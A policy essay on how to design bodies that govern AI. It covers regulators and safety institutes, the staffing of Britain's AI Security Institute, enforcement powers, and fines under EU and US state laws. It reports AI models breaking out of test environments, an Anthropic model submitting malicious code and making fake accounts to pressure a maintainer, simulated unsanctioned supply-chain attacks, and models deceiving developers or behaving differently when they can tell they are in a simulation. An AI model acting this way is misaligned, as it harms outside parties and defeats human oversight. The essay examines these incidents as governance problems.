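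"Regulator" is too strong a word for five of the nine, which have no enforcement powers: the AI Security Institute in Britain and the safety institutes of Canada, Germany, India and Australia. Among the 31 bodies created for AI, four have such powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, and the AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can act on what it finds. Governments have been founding what Stix calls analysers and leaving enforcement to existing organisations.

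Nine out of 144 is a small share partly because a country has many ministries and needs only one AI regulator. If each of the twenty jurisdictions had exactly one, the share would be only about 13%. The count also omits any body that the documents did not name, as well as the United States and China, home to most frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from them.

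A larger limitation is that the study records powers but not staff, budgets or results, so it cannot settle whether old bodies do the job worse than new ones. Formal powers can also mislead. The sample includes no binding Japanese law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert said that those who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". Some governments may also have withheld powers on purpose, because an institute that cannot punish companies may find it easier to persuade them to submit their models for testing. But if a test finds something serious and the company disagrees, the institute cannot use penalties to make it act.

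The study's best evidence for extending existing bodies comes from finance. Five of the documents concern financial services. None is a statute, yet 15 of their 21 provisions count as enforceable guidance, more than a quarter of all such provisions in the sample. A bank supervisor already has a register of the firms, regular contact with them and a mandate to prevent many of the harms in question. The guidance note on AI that the UAE's central bank issued in 2026 was formally soft law, but a bank that ignored it would have risked its licence.

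However, the supervisor has authority only over the firms it already oversees, and reporting duties tend to keep their old triggers. If an AI system fails without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or producing a suspicious transaction, those duties may not apply. South Korea has a general AI law, but its only channel for reporting serious AI incidents is through the financial supervisor, under voluntary guidelines. Regulators can partly fix this by changing what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for instance, told firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of deepfakes or generative AI.

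Extending existing bodies therefore looks like the better choice for regulating most uses of AI, but a poor one for regulating the models themselves. A medicines regulator knows hospitals and a bank supervisor knows banks, but few existing regulators have any relationship with the companies that train frontier models. Of the 97 sector-specific provisions in the study, four concern evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. To regulate the models, a government probably needs a new body or a thoroughly rebuilt one.

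### Path dependence, and the case for one central body

Whichever option a government picks, it will probably live with the choice for a long time, because early design choices make later changes harder (*path dependence*). Once a body exists, its staff learn its procedures, companies spend money to comply with them, and members with a favourable share of the votes don't want to give it up. In the 1990s the International Labour Organization struggled to change who took part in its work and how it made rules.

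Bodies can grow stronger, but this may take decades. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, review the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many people propose as a model for AI. Governments founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997.

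Designs also spread from one regime to the next. The system of targets and timetables in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change came largely from the Montreal Protocol, which had drawn on an earlier convention on air pollution. Most countries still frame their climate pledges as targets and timetables.

Founders can guard against this with scheduled renegotiations or a sunset clause, which ends a mandate on a set date unless somebody renews it. But each renewal or renegotiation gives opponents a chance to weaken the body. Britain's AI Security Institute shows a similar trade-off. It has no statutory mandate, so ministers can easily redirect it but could also easily close it.

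Cihon and colleagues used the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes to ask whether the world should have one central organisation for AI. Their main worry is that a poor design does the most damage when a single body is responsible for everything.

The case for centralisation rests on power and cost. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has such authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered small bodies seldom have that effect. Taking part in many bodies is also expensive. Poor countries and charities often cannot send delegates to every meeting as rich countries can, so fragmentation can unintentionally exclude them.

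One argument against it is that international negotiations can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues add that negotiations over new technologies tend to go slowly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

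Wide membership also tends to produce weak rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left, but the remaining members still had the lighter obligations. A central AI body would also have to choose between wide membership and strong commitments.

Other considerations can favour either one organisation or several. Lobbying one organisation costs less than lobbying twenty, but only the richest lobbies can afford to lobby twenty, so fragmentation may benefit them. Having several forums lets a powerful state move an issue to whichever one will do least about it. It also lets frustrated states go around a blocked forum, as they did when they negotiated the ban on landmines outside the UN's conventional weapons talks. By 2020, campaigners frustrated by those talks' slow progress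 on autonomous weapons had threatened to do the same.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralise. This is sensible, though a conclusion that depends on the body's design is hard to prove wrong. Their evidence is a set of instructive cases, not a systematic comparison, and they concede that the WTO's strength may owe a good deal to American backing. If so, a central AI organisation with the WTO's structure would have little of its power without the support of the United States and China.

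### International models and their rivals

Most proposals for international bodies are more modest than a single organisation for all of AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the functions that might need international cooperation into four possible bodies. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such bodies would affect.

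One possible body is a scientific panel similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its experts would establish what is known about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, so that governments could at least negotiate from the same facts. But the research is thin, and states may try to politicise it. Maas and Villalobos report another objection, that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, while AI has had nothing comparable. The UN has still gone ahead with a scientific panel on AI.

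Another option is a standard-setter like the International Civil Aviation Organization. It would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues doubt that it could keep its standards up to date, and they see no easy way to make countries join. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others that addresses the second problem. An international organisation would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, and members would put up trade barriers against any country without a certificate. Each country would regulate its own developers, so fewer foreign inspectors should handle trade secrets. The threat of trade barriers works only if the members' markets are too large for other countries to give up.

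A joint research body would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but work on making AI safe. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse that access, and the body would draw safety researchers away from the companies, which make the dangerous decisions first.

Finally, a distributor of access would acquire or develop advanced AI for countries that cannot afford it, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does with vaccines. AI is easier to misuse than a vaccine, because a model that helps a chemist in a poor country may also help someone make a weapon. Access alone may also not achieve much where people lack reliable internet or training. Still, the offer of access could give countries a reason to accept the standard-setter's rules.

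Maas and Villalobos divide institutions more finely, into seven models. They separate political forums from scientific panels and coordinating rules from enforcing them, and they add bodies for emergency response. They count 49 proposals for new AI institutions across these models. "An IAEA for AI" is especially popular, although critics doubt that inspectors could safeguard software as they do nuclear material. The review leaves ranking the models by how well they would work to further research.

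None of these functions strictly requires a new organisation. Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing bodies should perform them. Maas and Villalobos describe several rival approaches, including relying on strong domestic laws that also affect foreign companies, applying existing international law to AI, and adapting existing organisations.

The last of these has the most developed defence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for several overlapping bodies, mostly existing ones with wider mandates and a few new ones where necessary. Membership could vary by subject. All countries might join a body that shares the benefits of AI, while a smaller group with similar aims handles a sensitive security problem. Governments could also start with non-binding agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty. The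 paper admits that such a system may leave gaps, duplicate work and let dissatisfied countries set up rival forums.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Network architecture for global AI policy* and treat duplication as an advantage. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and keeps working when one part fails. They see several organisations tackling the same problem as a natural experiment, in which some will succeed and others fail. They think it is too early to try to consolidate AI governance while the technology is changing so quickly.

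This argument is stronger for analysers than for enforcers. Duplication helps analysers because if three institutes test the same model and two miss a flaw, the third may catch it. It may well hurt enforcers, because when three regulators apply different rules, a developer can move its business towards the mildest. The internet is a better comparison for analysis than for enforcement, because every network operator gains by using the same protocols as its neighbours, whereas an AI developer can gain from weaker rules in another jurisdiction. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had to add much of the internet's security and privacy protection afterwards.

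## The skills the body needs and how it gets them

A body that analyses AI models or enforces rules about them needs to know what the models can do, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that removing a dangerous capability from its model would take a year and make the model useless to chemists. A regulator with its own engineers and computers can test the claim. Otherwise it has to believe the company, reject the claim without evidence, or ask another developer, which probably has the same interest in the answer.

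Stix argues that this dependence lets companies shape the rules, possibly in their own favor. A company could do this without lying, for example by accurately describing three workable safety measures and leaving out a fourth that costs more. Stix thinks in-house testing could also benefit companies, because regulators who understand the technology are less likely to rush out a clumsy rule.

Hiring experts reduces this dependence, because an expert knows to ask for log files that somebody without that background may not know exist. But the developer still holds the training records, the internal test results and the newest model, and Stix accepts that the two sides may never be equal.

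### The skills, task by task

Testing models is the most obvious skill, but the body's work calls for at least nine.

| Skill | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Can this model help a beginner write malicious software, and would a better test give a different answer? |
| Security | Could someone steal the model, or could the model get out of the test environment? |
| Forecasting | What will models be able to do by the time a new law takes effect? |
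| Law | What may the body demand, and would its decision survive a challenge in court? |
| Investigation | Do the company's logs and emails match what it told the body? |
| Economics | How much does a developer gain by skipping a test, and how large would a fine have to be? |
| Social science | How do staff in a benefits office actually use the system, and what happens to the people it gets wrong? |
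| Diplomacy | Will another country accept these test results and share its own? |
| Management | Who decides when the engineers and the lawyers disagree, and why do good people keep leaving? |

The mix of skills the body needs depends on its role. A coordinator needs diplomats more than hackers, and an enforcer needs investigators to win in court.

Model evaluation is the hardest of these skills to hire for, because AI developers would want much the same abilities in their own researchers. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised a research job in 2025, it said it would test for, among other things, choosing research problems, writing code efficiently, and knowing how developers design and train frontier models.

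Management is easier to overlook. The Civil Service's *Director AISI*, an advert from June 2026, asks for someone who can build an institution as well as advise ministers and deal with developers. The director leads on policy, national security and operations, while a chief research officer of equal rank leads on science. The split makes sense because few people are good at both jobs, though it leaves open who decides when the two disagree.

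### Ways of getting people

Permanent staff are the best foundation because they remember what a company said last year and can learn from each round of tests. They also make outside advice more useful, since, as Stix points out, a body needs knowledgeable staff even to ask an outside panel the right questions.

Governments have difficulty recruiting AI specialists because they hire more slowly than AI companies. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the specialists AISI wanted normally expect to start work about a week after applying. British civil service jobs must usually be filled through fair and open competition, so in 2024 AISI asked the Commission, which regulates that process, for help.

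The Commission can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. It tried "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified types of role without a separate approval for each, if it gave them several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, allowed more hires as its confidence grew, and has since offered the method to other organisations. It also publishes the exemptions it approves for senior posts.

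Skipping open competition speeds up hiring, but it makes it easier for officials to hire their friends and denies outsiders a chance to apply. The interviews test whether a candidate is good, but not whether someone better would have applied if they had heard about the job. Exceptions are also time-limited, as the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* explains, so a body that relies on them has to keep replacing its experts or find them permanent posts.

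Special pay scales address the other obstacle. AISI set the research job outside the civil service's standard pay framework for technology staff. According to AISI's *Careers*, technical staff receive a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend like any other pay. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into their pensions. DSIT's *Strategy Lead*, a March 2026 advert for a non-technical post at the institute, offered £54,415. For a senior official to promote AI across departments, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000, as Dunton (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*.

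Higher pay for engineers can cause resentment among the lawyers and investigators who work beside them, and it still doesn't match private-sector pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting top technical people even though it pays less than the private sector. It can offer them interesting work instead, including early access to several companies' models and freedom to pursue research without having to ship a product. Early access therefore helps the institute recruit staff as well as test models. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI, the institute lost access for 17 days. If the loss had lasted longer, staff would probably have left.

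*Secondment* means borrowing someone from a company or university for a fixed period. The institute takes secondees, and its parent department ran an Expert Exchange Programme. A secondee from a developer knows how the company recently trained its models, which textbooks don't cover, but may also expect to return there and perhaps be promoted. A body can reduce this conflict of interest by keeping secondees away from decisions about their employers, or by borrowing mainly from universities, though academics may have research grants from the same companies.

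*Expert panels* cost little and bring in people who wouldn't take a government job. The AI Security Institute, for example, says its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Panels are good at challenging a plan, but they meet only occasionally, depend on papers staff prepare, and don't run tests. Members may also advise AI companies or invest in them, so the body should publish their interests.

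*Contracts with outside evaluators* let a body buy a specialised test without employing a specialist all year. The main risk is that a testing firm may have a reason not to upset developers, because it hopes to sell much more work to them than to the government. A body without its own evaluators also can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help define what a good evaluator must be able to do, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms that qualify. Certification would help with competence, but a certified firm would still have a reason not to upset the developers it hopes to work for.

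They also want the institute to help British testing firms win business. The government thinks the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. An institute that promotes these firms would have a reason to overlook their faults, so it would be safer for another body to promote them.

### People who have worked for both sides

All these routes draw on a small group of people, many of whom have worked for the companies in question. AISI's founding technical leaders included people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team.

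The familiarity with a developer that makes this experience valuable also creates a conflict. Someone who has written a developer's safety documents can spot what a new one leaves out, but may also accept the company's assumptions without question. Former employees may still own shares in the company. Current officials may hope to work there later, which gives them a reason to be agreeable now.

The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are to make officials sell their shares, keep them out of decisions about former employers, and require a waiting period before they join a company they oversaw. Each makes the job less attractive, and the field already has few candidates. A two-year ban on joining any AI company would be a serious sacrifice for a 28-year-old engineer whose skills date quickly. It seems reasonable to apply the strictest rules to those who decide on access, findings or penalties,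 and lighter ones to researchers who write testing software. Everyone should have to disclose their interests, because this is only a small burden on honest people.

### What the AI Security Institute has built

By its own figures, the AI Security Institute's technical staff grew quickly, from "over 30" on an older page to more than 100 by 2026. The institute then had roughly 200 staff in all, so almost half worked on policy, operations, delivery and other tasks.

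Figures announced at the launch of other public bodies give a rough sense of scale. In May 2024 the European Commission said it planned to employ more than 140 people in its AI Office, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists, though the Office has to enforce a law as well as study models. Singapore based its AI safety institute on an existing university centre, which it had founded in 2022 with S$50 million (then about US$36 million).

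AISI is much better funded than that. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October, without specifying how many years the money covers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the sum at about $161 million. Anthropic's reported computing deals are worth up to $517 billion, more than 3,000 times as much.

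The problem is smaller than the ratio suggests, since Anthropic has to train models and run them for millions of customers, while the institute only has to test them. AISI promises recruits "ample compute". The gap matters more for hiring, because a company with that budget can outbid a government for anyone it wants.

With these resources, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute has also funded more than 60 outside teams to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models surpassing expert baselines in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest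 picture yet*, ministers added that these were controlled tests, and that the Trends Report neither assessed real-world risks nor predicted the future.

It is harder to say how much good this has done. The claim that the institute has "driven concrete safety improvements" comes from its own job advert, and a count of tests doesn't measure what developers fixed because of them. Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, is better evidence because other evaluators use it when they could have chosen something else. They include several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States.

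The institute's advice also reaches people who can act on it. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence of this speeding up development, and that how far the effect would go was highly uncertain. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If the prime minister could have asked only developers, he might have received a more reassuring answer.

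The institute's critics point to harms its testing did not stop. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the government that analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her complaint is partly about the institute's powers, since it cannot block a release. But a team with excellent tests for biological weapons can also fail to test for other harms.

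Keeping the team together may now be harder than assembling it. Beaumont (2025), then director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* in December that he had joined only a few months earlier. By the following June the government was advertising for a director. In July the new Burnham government disbanded the institute's parent department and began merging its work into a larger one. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes a year, or about three generations of frontier models. Leung gave up her full-time post for personal reasons at the end of September but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the careers page described Geoffrey Irving as the institute's former chief scientist.

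Some turnover is healthy, and these people may have left for unrelated reasons. But an institute that recruits through a few well-known scientists can find it harder to hire when they leave. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them with new duties, such as funding research or leading the public sector's use of AI.

### When a test goes wrong

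In July 2026, one of the institute's tests affected people outside it. An Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute says that no harm resulted. It later published its analysis as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

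The incident follows from the purpose of such a body. Evaluators have to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone else who had removed them. They may also need realistic conditions, because a model tested without a real network may not show what it would do on one. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can therefore be riskier than ordinary use of it.

This is a strong argument for hiring security engineers alongside evaluators. It does little to support leaving the tests to companies, because OpenAI's internal evaluations had already gone wrong in a similar way, with more serious results. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November, lists agents breaking out of test environments among the incidents that have damaged public trust in AI. A public tester has more to lose from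 such a failure than a company does, since companies give it access partly because they trust it to be careful.

On 1 October the AI Security Institute published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work still to do. A few days earlier it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Such simulations can reveal dangerous behaviour without putting real projects at risk, although a model might behave differently if it can tell it is in a simulation.

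The institute also investigated itself, and it deserves credit for publishing the findings. But a government that expects developers to accept outside scrutiny after an accident should arrange the same for its own testers.

### Different disciplines and different lives

Stix distinguishes diversity of expertise, across fields such as law, computer science and social science, from diversity of background, including class, ethnicity and political outlook. Hiring managers can easily confuse the two, but a body needs both because having one doesn't produce the other.

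Knowledge that comes from living with a system's effects is a form of expertise, but it doesn't replace professional training. An engineer, a lawyer, an economist and a sociologist who all grew up in prosperous parts of London could design a careful test of a system that detects benefit fraud. But they might not think to test what happens when three families share an address, which someone who had lived that way would ask about right away. A dozen engineers from different countries and social classes would probably think of more ways for the system to fail, but perhaps none of them would know how to collect evidence that a court will accept.

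Hiring rules affect the two kinds of diversity differently. AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles and will sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Many posts also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. The institute may therefore have to wait years before it can show the most secret evidence to an engineer hired from abroad.

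Member countries of international bodies often expect a share of the jobs. Stix warns that such quotas can follow national political agendas and ignore what expertise the body needs. Quotas also don't guarantee staff with varied backgrounds, since a country may send only officials from its capital. When quotas determine who is hired, outside networks of experts can provide some of the knowledge the staff lack.

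### Whether AI tools can fill the gap

A body that can't hire enough experts may hope that AI will do some of their work, and to a modest extent it already does. In the civil service's staff survey, 57% of people at DSIT said AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. An hour is less than 3% of a full working week, and the figures are self-reported.

The bigger gains are likely in work that people don't have time to do themselves. Tests of AI agents can produce far more transcripts than a team can read. In 2026 the institute released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did, choose what to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. This division of labour is sensible because the evaluator can still read the original transcript.

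Relying on AI can also bring back the dependence that in-house experts were meant to reduce. The best models come from the companies that the body oversees, so a regulator might end up using a developer's model to judge that developer's safety report. Funding can create the same dependence. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may be excellent value, but a lab that builds its methods around them will find it awkward to criticise the donors or switch to another company's model. A regulator can partly protect itself by using rival companies' models, or models it can run on its own computers, and by having people recheck a sample of the results.

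Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considers how much such a body should hand over to AIs by looking at American administrative law, which deals with a similar problem. Congress creates agencies because they know more than it does about subjects such as medicines or power stations. Their greater knowledge also makes them hard to oversee, and they may drift from their purpose or come under the influence of the industries they regulate. Over the past century, courts and legislators have developed ways of using expertise that they can't fully check.

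One approach is to limit what is delegated. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and has to be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might likewise keep certain decisions about AI for themselves, such as what level of risk is unacceptable, or at least closely supervise any AI that helps with them.

The law also requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. A judge may not know whether a chemical is safe at five parts per million, but can check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. The agency must give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of later. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and consider comments from the public, who often know things that officials don't. Caputo would require an AI that makes governance decisions to consider human comments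 too.

He gives the example of setting a threshold at which a new model needs a full risk assessment. An AI following clear instructions could study the evidence, propose a threshold and explain it. An accountable person would then accept or reject the threshold.

The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision, whether or not it describes how the model decided. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings, and monitoring of their written reasoning, will eventually let people understand an AI's decisions better than an official's. That may happen, but judging by the institute's November letter, nobody should count on it yet. Officials can also lose their jobs for inventing reasons, and there is no obvious equivalent penalty for a model.

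Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary, and the law he draws on is changing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that govern them, because it thought deference gave agencies too much freedom. Still, his examples all assume a person who can recognise a bad proposal. With AI tools, thirty good evaluators could do the work of many more, but without any evaluators the body would have no way to tell when the tools were wrong.

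## The powers that let a body see and act

Evaluators who can recognise a rigged test still need access to the results and a way to make the developer rerun the test. A legislature can give them seven main powers, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it achieves | Legal basis it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | Warns users and embarrasses a careless developer | Little beyond the body's mandate, though confidentiality agreements may limit it |
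| Request information | Gets documents from developers that want to cooperate | None |
| Compel information | Gets documents from the rest, and makes a false answer risky | A statute saying what the body may demand and the penalty for refusing |
| Inspect | Lets the body test the model and read the logs itself | A statute granting access, with protection for trade secrets |
| Order changes | Gets a dangerous model fixed or off the market | A statute setting out the grounds, with a right of appeal |
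| Fine | Makes a breach cost money | A statute that defines the breach and caps the fine |
| Require approval before release | Stops a dangerous product before anyone buys it | A statute that bans release without approval and says how to earn it |

The order is rough because a damning report can cost a developer more in lost customers than a small fine would. The powers also depend on one another. A body can't justify an order without evidence, and a developer that skipped its tests is unlikely to volunteer the records. Documents contain only what the company wrote down, so a body that doubts them has to inspect. A statute may not be enough to get its inspectors in. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, although Congress had authorised the inspections.

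### Four laws compared

Schwab and colleagues found that most bodies that evaluate AI have only the powers at the top of the table. Of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Three American states outside that sample have passed laws on frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The law firm Latham & Watkins compares the three laws in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

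| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August | Yes, since 1 January | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Can officials test a model? | Yes | No | No | No, but private auditors will check compliance |
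| Can officials order a model changed or withdrawn? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Used so far? | Information requests only | No known penalty | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |

Suppose the EU's AI Office suspects that a developer skipped its tests for hacking ability. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the Office can escalate. It first demands the test records. If these are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem or, in the extreme case,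 recall the model. The Office may negotiate before giving an order, and the Commission can then make the developer's promises legally binding. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms the cap on fines in the table. Developers also risk a fine for giving misleading answers or refusing access, according to Cornelißen's (2026) German report, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

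So far the Office has used the mildest of these powers. Cornelißen reports that it sent its August requests to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with it. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. Constantin (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, but there is no sign that it has ordered a change or fined anyone.

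A fine could take years. Christoph points to the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

The AI Act may also not cover the incidents that prompted the requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes such testing. If they are right, the strongest AI law in the world does not cover the testing stage, when the year's best-known accidents happened.

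*California SB 53* (2025) relies on large developers to report on themselves. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office reviews the reports, but the law doesn't entitle it to the logs behind them. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and must do so in court. The public can't see the reports because the law exempts them from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

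Many alarming events may never reach the office. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. It might qualify under another clause, about models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline for reports but use nearly the same definition, so developers wouldn't have to report many of these events there either.

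On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 would allow a penalty only if OpenAI had broken one of the law's specific duties, for example by failing to follow its own framework.

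A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to strengthen its rules by issuing regulations, including further reporting duties after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

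The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This registration requirement is a little like a licence, but developers don't have to show that their models are safe. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

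Of the three states, only Illinois will require outside audits. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can also forbid note-taking and redact the audit report before the state receives it, so the auditor will know more about the developer than the officials who enforce the law. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because accountants lack AI expertise and AI researchers lack audit experience.

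Another gap in all three states is that every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a very capable model would face no fine under these laws for failing to report one.

### What the fines would deter

Under the deterrence condition, a developer that cares only about money complies when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it would gain from a breach. The laws look very different from one another when real figures are used.

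A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $1 million, the largest first fine in any of the three states, in about ten and a half minutes. The maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

Suppose that a new model would add 2% to revenue, or $1 billion a year, and that skipping a safety test lets the developer release it a month early. Skipping the test then gains the developer about $83 million. Neither a $1 million fine nor the $3 million fine for repeat offenders can deter this, even if the state detects every breach. A $1.5 billion fine deters it as long as the chance of detection is above 5.6%.

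This comparison somewhat overstates the strength of the EU's penalties. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the EU calculates its cap from the previous financial year. If the developer's revenue had tripled in a year to $50 billion, the maximum would be only $500 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 17% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. The comparison also understates the states' penalties a little. California fines each violation, so one shortcut that broke several duties could cost several million dollars, and a public lawsuit would also hurt the developer's reputation. But it would take at least 84 separate violations for the fines alone to outweigh the gain.

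The power to withdraw a model may well deter more than the power to fine. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing two months of European sales would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than the largest possible fine. The threat may not be very believable, though, since European companies that had built products on the model would suffer too.

Fines have a more basic limit, which no percentage of turnover can fix. A company can't pay more than it has, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster doesn't cost it any more. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion to society. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion saves only $1 billion in expected payments, so it skips the precaution,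 even if the courts are certain to hold it liable. Even a developer that could pay for all the damage couldn't compensate the people who died.

### Approval before release

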